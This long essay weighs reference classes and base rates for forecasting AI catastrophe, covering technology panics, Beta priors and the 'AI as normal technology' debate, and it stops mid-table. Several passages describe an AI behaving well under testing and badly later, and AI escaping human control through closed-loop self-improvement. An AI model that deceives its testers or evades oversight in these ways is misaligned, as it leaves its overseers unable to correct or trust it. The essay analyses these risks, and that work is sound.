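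(In fact the puzzle's numbers settle the matter. If Alfred had not paid, the other nine Scouts and the other two Canadians would make eleven payers, one too many. With 20 payers in the crowd, the puzzle would work as intended.)

Advanced AI is in Alfred's position because it is a new technology and may also be a more capable rival. Neither class contains the other, and nobody has data on things that belong to both. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) deals with this kind of case, but it starts from accurate frequencies for each class, and optimists and pessimists have not agreed on those either.

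The philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter condition: the class must be homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the probability of the outcome. Visitors to Yellowstone are not homogeneous, because separating the hikers from the people near the road changes the risk greatly. Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite set of data can prove a class is homogeneous, since that would mean checking every possible division. In practice, people check the divisions they think might matter. With two or three past transitions, even one division leaves a class with a single member.

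Statisticians can test which features make a good reference class. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, tested several using data on 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. To forecast a firm's sales growth, they found earlier firms that resembled it in one respect, such as a profit margin within one percentage point of its own, and used those firms' later growth as the range of likely outcomes. They checked where the firm's actual growth fell in that range, and repeated the test for many firms and years. If a class is suitable, a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast outcomes, a tenth in the next, and so on. Past profit margins were a particularly good basis for choosing similar firms.

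This method replaces a lot of judgement with measurement, but it needs many cases with known outcomes. It also assumes that whatever links margins to growth stays much the same over time. Nobody can test reference classes for AI catastrophe this way, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

Roth and Tolbert show how far data can settle disagreements when people make many predictions. Suppose two hospitals each have a model that predicts a patient's chance of returning within twelve weeks. For one group of patients, the first model's predictions average 40 percent and the second's average 20 percent. Whatever share of the group returns, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more. The hospitals can correct that model, look for the next group on which the models disagree, and repeat the process. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 patient records would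 be enough to bring two fairly good models within 5 points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

The outcome of a single prediction may be weak evidence about which reference class was the better choice. In 2020, two forecasters disagreed about whether Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, would still be alive on 1 January 2021. One began with actuarial tables for American women of 58, which gave a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. The other thought that most of the risk to Maxwell had nothing to do with natural death, and the two debated figures as high as 10 percent. Maxwell survived, but her chance of survival was 99.7 percent on the low figure and 90 percent on the high one, a ratio of only about 1.1, so the outcome hardly favours either forecaster.

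An AI catastrophe is a single prediction of this kind. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities are still useful because they let us track who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. Such a track record would help with questions about what AI will be able to do next year, but someone could answer those well and still be badly wrong about whether people will keep control of AI.

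### When a causal model replaces the class

Armstrong proposed a different way out in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017). He argued that reference class tennis stops once people have a model that explains the data. His example is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An education minister who plans to reward schools for higher test scores could look up how similar schemes turned out, but would have to decide which schemes were similar. However, we know why such schemes fail. Schools can raise scores without teaching children any better, and the reward gives them a reason to do so.

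Understanding this also lets us predict when the law will not hold. A central bank can target national output because no single shoe factory gains anything by faking its sales to influence the figure. But if the government pays the factory's manager for each pair of shoes, the manager has a strong reason to cheat. A list of past targets isn't enough to work out which of them a new one resembles. We also need the model, which identifies the relevant feature: whether the people who control the measure gain by distorting it.

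A good model can even support estimates of events that nobody has seen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size, so they can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe will hit the Earth. We have records of small AI accidents too, but no known law connects how often they happen with the chance of losing control of a far more capable system.

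Armstrong used his argument against Hanson's growth modes. He objected that the data were thin and that farming and industry each have decent explanations of their own, which leave no room for a common cause. A commenter replied that he didn't see the strong reasons Armstrong claimed to have. He suggested that changes in how innovations spread might explain several of the transitions, and said that the industrial revolution has too many theories and too little evidence to test them. When Armstrong asked whether newly discovered documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural one, the commenter said that a large enough find might.

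Here they disagreed about the model itself. If the transitions have a common cause, Hanson's series is a real class and may continue; otherwise it is a list of unrelated events. Goodhart's law is useful because people have seen it at work in many schools and factories, and Armstrong says the aim is a model with enough variables and data. Optimists and pessimists have causal accounts of what advanced AI will do, but neither side has been able to test its account on many cases. Arguing about causes instead of classes helps them say more exactly where they disagree, though it doesn't settle who is right.

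### Inside views all the way down

If we need a model of the world to choose a reference class, the outside view may seem to be a kind of inside view. A superforecaster made this argument in 2020 in *Multitudinous outside views*, writing that "it starts to seems like inside-views all the way down". For example, to estimate how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live, a demographer might use 37-year-old North Korean men as the reference class, while a political scientist might use dictators of small countries. A still narrower class, dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme, has only one member. The superforecaster expected a dozen AI researchers to offer at least a dozen reference classes for AI, and recommended consulting several models.

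Choosing a reference class requires some belief about what makes cases similar, but it may take far less knowledge than predicting the outcome from its causes. Kahneman's colleague Fox only had to believe that teams writing curricula are much alike. People who disagree about how a project will go can often agree on the class beforehand, and seeing the count can then change their minds.

Choosing a reference class for AI takes nearly the same knowledge as making the forecast. To decide whether advanced AI belongs with electricity or with a rival species, we have to know whether it will pursue its own goals and whether people will be able to stop it. Anyone who knew that would hardly need the base rate. The superforecaster's phrase is nearly true of AI, though it is wrong about railways and curricula.

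The choice of reference class matters more when reasonable classes give very different base rates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20 percent depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough to set a premium. They place AI extinction at the far end of the same spectrum and describe its lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". They also claim that comparisons such as the industrial revolution provide no information about losing control of AI. This goes too far, because if the difference is one of degree, even a poor comparison should provide a little evidence.

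Some reference classes are still better than others. Roth and Tolbert recall an evening when the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, was walking through his club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she had apparently used race to guess his job. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. The uniform was a much better guide than race, and she ignored it, so her choice of reference class was a mistake.

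Results can also show that a reference class was a bad choice. The superforecaster remembers tournament questions about asset prices for which others built models from past prices. The superforecaster instead used the forecast implied by the prices of options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell later at a set price, and scored far better. For AI, we can at least reject a class if it leaves out something known to affect the outcome, or if its author picked the members by how they turned out. Several classes will probably pass both tests, so someone who reports the base rate from only one of them is hiding most of the uncertainty.

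### When a case has left its class

Even a good reference class can go out of date. The August 2025 LessWrong post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that this is happening to the base rates people use to plan their careers. Those rates come from people who worked without AI, and the post calls them as obsolete as "estimates of travel time from the age of horses". It argues that projects that would have taken a lifetime in 2015 might now take months, and that people should be more ambitious because the best outcome is now far better while the worst is still complete failure.

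A mathematician in their twenties replied that AI tools made them at most 1.25 times as productive, and asked who was getting a speed-up of five times or more. If the thesis students in the planning-fallacy experiment had worked 1.25 times as fast, they would have taken about 44 days instead of 55.5, and their prediction of 34 days would still have been much too optimistic. At five times the speed, they would have finished in about 11 days, and their past record would have been useless for predicting how long they would take. The mathematician was describing the tools of August 2025. AI has become far more capable since, so the figure is a poor guide to how productive it makes people now.

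A project can also stop fitting its reference class for one outcome while still fitting it for another. The post acknowledges that a start-up can still fail to find customers. AI may make old records of how long programming takes useless without much changing the share of new products that nobody wants. The founder therefore has to ask which outcome the base rate describes and whether AI has changed the causes of that outcome.

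Yellowstone's bear injuries before 1979 are a clear example of a reference class that went out of date. Bears injured people often in those years, and most of the injuries involved bears that had learned to eat human food and garbage. In 1970 the park began to install bear-proof bins, enforce its food storage rules and remove bears that kept coming back. Gunther and Atkins start their count in 1979, when that work was largely complete. They could justify dropping the earlier years because they knew what had caused most of the injuries, knew the park had dealt with it, and could see that conflicts between bears and people had fallen afterwards.

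People often think their case has left a reference class when it has not. Railway planners had better forecasting methods but the same incentive to underestimate costs, so the overruns continued. A pessimist who says that advanced AI is no longer just another technology therefore has to name something new about it, such as the ability to make its own plans, and show that earlier technologies stayed under control partly because they lacked it. An optimist who keeps AI in the class has to show that whatever kept those technologies under control will still work on a system that can plan around it.

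## Past technology panics and failed doomsday predictions

A common argument for optimism about AI starts from technologies that people once feared and now take for granted. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have often predicted disaster from new technologies.
2. Those disasters did not happen.
3. Fears about AI are of the same kind.
4. So fears about AI are probably wrong.

In 2010, taw proposed a broader version of the same idea, a reference class of beliefs that a new world is coming. The first premise is easy to document, but the second and third depend on which old fears go into the class and what counts as a fear coming true.

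### From comic books to nuclear war

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and named electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He argues similarly that people feared mass unemployment from mechanical looms, from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Andreessen does not treat this record as proof. He grants that many new technologies have done harm and that a panic may grow out of a legitimate concern. His case that AI will not cause extinction rests mainly on a separate, inside-view claim that AI is code which people own and control and which has no goals of its own.

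The policy analyst Adam Thierer gave the argument some of its vocabulary in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), which defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to the arrival or use of media or technologies, "especially by the young". His examples include dime novels, comic books, films, music and video games. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to AI and quotes the definition without its last four words. The omission matters because the fear that comics will corrupt children is not obviously the same kind of fear as the fear that people will lose control of their machines.

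In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how fears about new technologies come and go. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Hardly anyone worries about radio now. In Orben's cycle, the public becomes alarmed by a new technology and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory left over from the last technology, and attention shifts to a newer one before they get far. Orben argues that the research comes too late to guide policy, not that new technologies are harmless.

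Other writers use predictions that civilisation would end, which are closer to the AI case. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, lists many in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no popular fear of this sort before the First World War. Since then, people have expected civilisation to end because of ever deadlier weapons, nuclear fallout, nuclear winter (soot from burning cities blocking out the sun), overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. In 1932 the politician Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. It survived the Second World War, which killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century.

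In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller cites several confident predictions of war or the end of life, including Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht compares AI forecasts with two books about population and resources. *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the zoologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) backed similar fears with a computer simulation.

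Journalists offer blunter versions. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Kitson (2026) writes that an "unnecessary and overblown existential panic" comes with any new technology. His examples include grey goo (runaway nanomachines that copy themselves), "Frankenfoods" and newspaper warnings from the 1940s that computers would reduce people to "degenerate serfs". In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide". *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* is milder. It notes that people worried about the privacy risks of early portable cameras, and later of drones, until they got used to them, and infers only that some of today's concerns about AI may fade in the same way.

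Opponents of AI use the argument too. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses extinction warnings from staff at the AI company Anthropic by listing things technology executives got wrong. Bill Gates, for instance, said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Several of the examples are failed promises, though, so the list gives as much reason to distrust the industry's reassurances as its warnings.

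### What goes into the class

These writers count different things. Those who count panics start from how the public reacted, while those who count warnings start from people who said they had evidence of danger. A count of inventions would also have to include those that nobody feared, such as chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that seemed safe for decades before scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer.

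Thierer says that every technopanic relies on threat inflation, which the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define as stirring up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". If a fear has to be exaggerated to count as a panic, then the second premise is true by definition, and a justified warning can never enter the class. Anyone who wants to put AI in the class must then first do the disinterested analysis and find that the fears are exaggerated, and by that point the record of other panics adds little.

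The way people collect cases matters too. Andreessen relies on Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper articles warning about technologies such as typewriters, radio and air travel. A guest essay in the Daily Maverick calls all of these articles "amusing in hindsight". Early warnings about asbestos, which proved correct, would not be amusing, so a collection like this is unlikely to show how often warnings were right.

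Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a hand-picked example is weak evidence. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred things matter in a war, each side will be better at some of them, so a person looking for a Russian advantage was bound to find one. The tanks would be slight evidence only if the person had come across them by chance. Similarly, everyone already knew that at least one past fear was groundless, so hearing about a particular one should change nobody's mind. Alexander admits that he once liked an argument of the same form from the other side of the debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

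Another difficulty is deciding which predictions have failed. Fallout and nuclear winter were predicted to follow a large nuclear war, so the absence of such a war does not show that the predictions were wrong. Landau-Taylor argues that the science behind both was poor, and he may be right, but that is an inside-view argument. Global warming is still under way, so predictions about it cannot all be judged yet. Newspapers in the 1940s warned of computers taking control, which is much the same fear people have about AI today, so anyone who counts that warning as a failure is assuming that AI will not take control.

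A fear also doesn't become false when people lose interest in it. Landau-Taylor thinks the public gives an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then stops paying attention, usually without anyone having refuted the core argument. Similarly, a panic in Orben's cycle can end because a newer technology has come along.

Recht's own argument weakens the third premise, that AI fears are of the same kind. He calls scenarios of AI doom "design documents, not forecasts", because companies with trillions of dollars to spend are trying to build the machines the scenarios describe, whereas nobody was trying to cause the famines Ehrlich predicted. If Recht is right about the companies, the failure of *The Population Bomb* is weak evidence about whether such machines will arrive.

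### Warnings that came true

In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain took another century to ban asbestos completely. Both materials injured very large numbers of people after these warnings.

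Alexander lists leaded petrol, tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin among many dangers that people took too lightly. He argues that anyone who wants to dismiss a fear as another moral panic first has to show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers. He says this is something "nobody has done" and that it may be impossible in principle.

Some warnings that people now laugh at were partly right. The prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, replies that people warned that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and that the shops did become breeding grounds for revolution. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. algon33 still thinks these inventions were worth it, and that the critics exaggerated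 the damage and missed the benefits. Whether such a warning counts as correct therefore depends on whether one asks if the harm occurred or if the world got worse.

None of these warnings was about extinction, so an optimist can fairly exclude them by counting only predictions that civilisation would end. All of those predictions have failed, but the narrower class also excludes the panics about novels, comics, radios and cars that made the list so long.

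A warning can also look false because people acted on it. By Landau-Taylor's own account, industrial pollution stopped being a threat after engineers developed air scrubbers and better landfills and most wealthy countries made industry use such methods in the 1970s. Manufacturers also replaced chlorofluorocarbons. The Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, is harder to classify. Programmers spent years fixing it before January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or little would have gone wrong anyway. Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". That is a reason for hope about AI, but only if someone takes the danger seriously.

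### Zero catastrophes in *n* cases

Suppose the class contains *n* feared technologies and none of them ended civilisation. The observed rate is zero, yet few people would conclude that the next one cannot do so. Statisticians often deal with this by starting from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate seems before any cases come in. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as if one had already seen *a* catastrophes and *b* cases without one. After *n* real cases without a catastrophe, the estimated chance for the next case is:

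*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

People who want to assume little often use a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). Others use a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible and gives 1/(*n* + 2). The last column of the table shows the highest risk per case that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record.

| Cases without a catastrophe | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Estimate with a uniform prior | Risk per case that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a clean record |
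|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 percent | 20 percent | 63 percent |
| 7 | 6.3 percent | 11 percent | 35 percent |
| 10 | 4.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 26 percent |
| 100 | 0.5 percent | 1.0 percent | 3 percent |

The numerator comes entirely from the prior because the record contains no catastrophes. Both priors in the table start from an estimate of 50 percent, which is implausibly high for a technology like the typewriter. A Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior starts from 1 percent and has the same weight as Beta(0.5, 0.5). After ten cases it gives 0.09 percent, a fiftieth of the 4.5 percent that Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives for the same record.

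The number of cases is just as open to choice. Landau-Taylor's list has seven predictions besides AI. If a prediction counts only once it has been tested, fallout and nuclear winter drop out because there was no nuclear war, pollution because governments acted, and global warming because it is not over. The remaining three, interwar weapons, overpopulation and resource depletion, give an estimate of 12.5 percent instead of 6.3. An optimist can instead add panics about comics, cameras and coffee until the list reaches 100 and the estimate falls to 0.5 percent. The formula gives comic books the same weight as nuclear weapons, although people could tell without the record that comics would not kill everyone.

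These figures are estimates of the risk from AI only if AI is a typical member of the class, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether it is.

### Nobody records an extinction

Even a long record of failed extinction predictions may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because no one would be left to record a correct one. If civilizations on 1,000 planets each invent ten dangerous technologies, and each technology has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 904 planets will survive all ten. If the chance is 50 percent, about one will. Historians on any surviving planet will find that all ten fears of extinction were false alarms, whether the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent.

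Survival can still be evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Likewise, surviving ten technologies was much more likely if they were fairly safe. Philosophers still dispute how to weigh such evidence. The formula gives survival full weight, as if an observer outside the planet had watched all ten cases.

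Smaller disasters don't have this problem, because survivors would have recorded them. No technology on these lists has killed a tenth of humanity. If new technologies often came close to wiping everyone out, some should have killed a tenth or a third of the population by now. The record is therefore decent evidence that new technologies in general are not that dangerous.

How much this tells us about AI depends on whether AI disasters would come in all sizes. Astronomers can learn about large asteroid impacts from small ones because asteroids vary in size. But some pessimists expect a capable AI to behave well until it is strong enough to take control, in which case there might be few medium-sized disasters beforehand. We can't judge whether to expect this from the history of radio and cars, because it depends on how such AI systems work.

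*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only from past experience. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on the historical record covers only the first group. American insurers already have to go beyond that record. In 2024, a federal terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. They had no past attack of that kind to count, so they worked from details such as the amount of caesium and the direction of the wind.

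Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write similar scenarios for AI, and they want underwriters to put probabilities on them. They think this would also restrain some pessimists, because spelling out a scenario step by step may show that it is implausible. The probabilities would still be judgements, with no record to check them against.

### How reliable is alarm?

The technology-panic argument is strongest as a claim about people. The panic over comic books shows that people raise false alarms, whether or not comics resemble AI. Landau-Taylor argues that there is great public demand for stories in which technology destroys civilisation, so audiences accept arguments with large gaps. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. If people's alarm depends partly on how unfamiliar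 a technology is, their alarm is a poor guide to how dangerous the technology is.

An example with invented figures shows how much the rate of false alarms could matter. Suppose that 5 percent of important new technologies are very dangerous, and that people raise the alarm about 90 percent of those. If they also raise it about 5 percent of the harmless ones, an alarm is 18 times as likely for a dangerous technology as for a harmless one, and a technology that prompts an alarm has about a 49 percent chance of being dangerous. If they raise it about 60 percent of the harmless ones, an alarm is only 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous technology, and the chance falls to about 7 percent. Past panics are evidence that the second case is closer to the truth.

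But the argument cannot take the estimate below 5 percent. If people panic about every technology that matters, as Andreessen says they do, then they panic equally often about dangerous and harmless ones, and the alarm leaves the chance of danger at its initial 5 percent. The chance would fall below that only if people worried less about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones. Tobacco and leaded petrol might suggest that they do, but in that case we should be most afraid of the technologies that nobody complains about.

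The record of panics can therefore justify ignoring the mere fact that many people fear AI, but it is not a basis for the 5 percent figure or a rebuttal to any particular argument about what AI will do. Landau-Taylor accepts this. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that the danger is surely closer than it was in 1918 because technology has become more destructive. He also asks pessimists for an argument with no missing steps, which is reasonable regardless of how earlier fears turned out.

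Pessimists can reply that the alarm about AI comes partly from experts, including people who build it. Experts may well be more reliable than the public, but Preston and Ehrlich were experts too, as was Szilard, who popularised the idea of a bomb designed to spread lasting radiation. Henderson, who was right about lead, was also an expert. To learn how much more reliable experts' warnings are, researchers would have to choose technologies without looking at how they turned out, then collect and check experts' warnings about each one.

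They would also have to note how sure each expert was. Mueller complains that people who now give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade will be able to say, if nothing happens, that they were "90 percent right". One decade without disaster would indeed hardly test their forecast, but for the same reason, failed predictions are weak evidence against anyone who gave them only a 10 percent chance. If that figure were correct, ten independent forecasts of this kind would still all pass without a disaster about 35 percent of the time, and it would take 29 to bring that below 5 percent. Baldwin and Morgenthau said disaster was certain, so a single failure proved them wrong.

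## Earlier general-purpose technologies

Optimists can leave comic books and coffee off their list and compare AI only with what economists call general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and change it over decades. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. The usual examples are steam power, electricity, computers and the internet. Optimists conclude from these cases that change comes slowly and that societies adapt by fixing problems as they appear.

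### Forty years of electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest version of the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their main historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David, who studied how factories adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly forty years the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Working out these changes took experiments in many industries.

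Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* says that electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, but this is the same case again. The article's other example shows that early effects can mislead. American railways at first increased the number of horses, because people still needed them to carry goods between the station and the farm.

### The stages from invention to adaptation

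Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. In a 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution. They reject the view of AI as "a separate species", an autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being. They call their thesis a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The history of electricity is mainly relevant to the prediction. Some critics of the technology industry dislike the label too. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, objects to calling AI normal at all.

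Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's World Bank slides.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
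| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to agree on the changes |

The stages also influence each other, because developers learn from what happens when people use their products. This learning can take a long time when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved reliable.

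Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. As a hypothetical example, suppose a technology needs five years of invention and product development, then 35 years of reorganisation. Eliminating the first stage would still leave 35 years of reorganisation.

### A base rate and a mechanism

This argument uses the base rate that earlier general-purpose technologies took several decades to go from invention to wide use. It also makes the causal claim that they took so long because people had to reorganise their work around them.

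The base rate is weak on its own because it rests on only three cases, electricity, computers and the internet, and it isn't clear which date to count from for AI. Forty years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 ended in 1996, while forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 will end in 2062. Counting from 2022 requires a reason to treat ChatGPT, rather than some earlier system, as the equivalent of Edison's power station.

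The conclusion depends on the causal claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor more or less say so. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their reply to critics, describes the core of their thesis as a causal framework, not any particular forecast. In the original essay, they acknowledge assuming that AI is "sufficiently similar" to past technologies for the usual patterns of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

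The mechanism also supports a narrower prediction than the base rate. It gives reason to expect slow change where many people have to reorganise before AI is useful, but not where a small group can use AI without waiting for anyone else.

### What follows for catastrophic risk

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the *Guide* that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that someone could accept one and reject the other. Many readers nonetheless take slow diffusion to be the reason they are relaxed about catastrophe. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. For misuse, they rely instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

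Narayanan and Kapoor draw on history in their argument about accidents. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators made them bear the costs. They see the same thing happening with self-driving cars. Waymo had the most cautious reputation and is ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. They admit that the outcome was worse for social media, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product and regulators were slow to act.

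Narayanan and Kapoor address misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, by arguing that companies test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI might also behave well during tests and badly later, but they call this "a mere engineering problem" because they think developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

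Industrial history supports the idea that societies fix problems, though usually after many people have been hurt. In the early decades of the car, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility, and transport standards took over a century to develop. Societies can learn this way from AI only if smaller disasters come first, and some pessimists doubt that they will.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that policy should favour resilience (preparing society to withstand and recover from harm) over nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI). They argue that nonproliferation would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a powerful model leaked.

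### Technologies that did not plan

Critics argue that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the electric motor, because it could design better versions of itself and decide where to deploy them. The most detailed critique is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander co-wrote. The same research group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at virtually every task within a few years.

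The critics first argue that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts still rely on decades-old statistical methods for high-stakes predictions. The critics reply that doctors started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

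The critics' second objection concerns the example of self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The critics infer that self-driving cars took two decades because current AI needs much more data than a person does, and they see no reason to assume that AI always will.

The third matters most for the risk of catastrophe. In their scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company faces few regulations and already knows how to use AI, so it could use its models to start the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky described, before most other firms had changed anything. *Lab vs. Life*, which compares the two positions, notes that in *AI 2027* superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research lab, while Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on feedback from the outside world.

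Other critics concentrate on what AI could do without help. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, AI could do much of the reorganising that took factory managers decades. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about slow effects on jobs but not the one about safety. He points out that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, uses a different reference class and compares human-like AI to a new form of intelligent life, of a kind people have not dealt with since the Neanderthals.

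Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations still control adoption. An AI system can act only with the permissions, money and equipment that people give it, and it can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They also think their critics confuse access with use. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

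This reply works well for hospitals, where the law, insurers and professional codes all restrain a reckless doctor. It is weaker for an AI company that uses its own models for research. That company also controls adoption, but it gains from removing human delays, and no outside body has to approve each step. If organisations are the safeguard, safety depends heavily on the least careful organisation with a very capable model.

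Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position on self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though a footnote in the *Guide* conceded that it would then be more likely to be wrong. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he was not very worried about one. In a later comment on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, could break human control, and he suggested regulating it. Both sides therefore now name recursive self-improvement as an event that could take AI out of its reference class.

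### What the figures show

Early figures on the adoption of generative AI could support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study which found that 40 percent of American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers, which cost far more to buy, had reached only 20 percent after three years. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. AI therefore spread faster than the PC by number of users, but may have spread more slowly by hours of use.

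Another of their figures now partly undermines their argument. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically in 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The earlier low use was due partly to a badly designed menu, an obstacle that one product update removed, and not only to slow-changing habits.

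Sources from 2026 give a more current picture:

| Finding | Fits slow diffusion? |
|---|---|
| US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent (May) | Yes |
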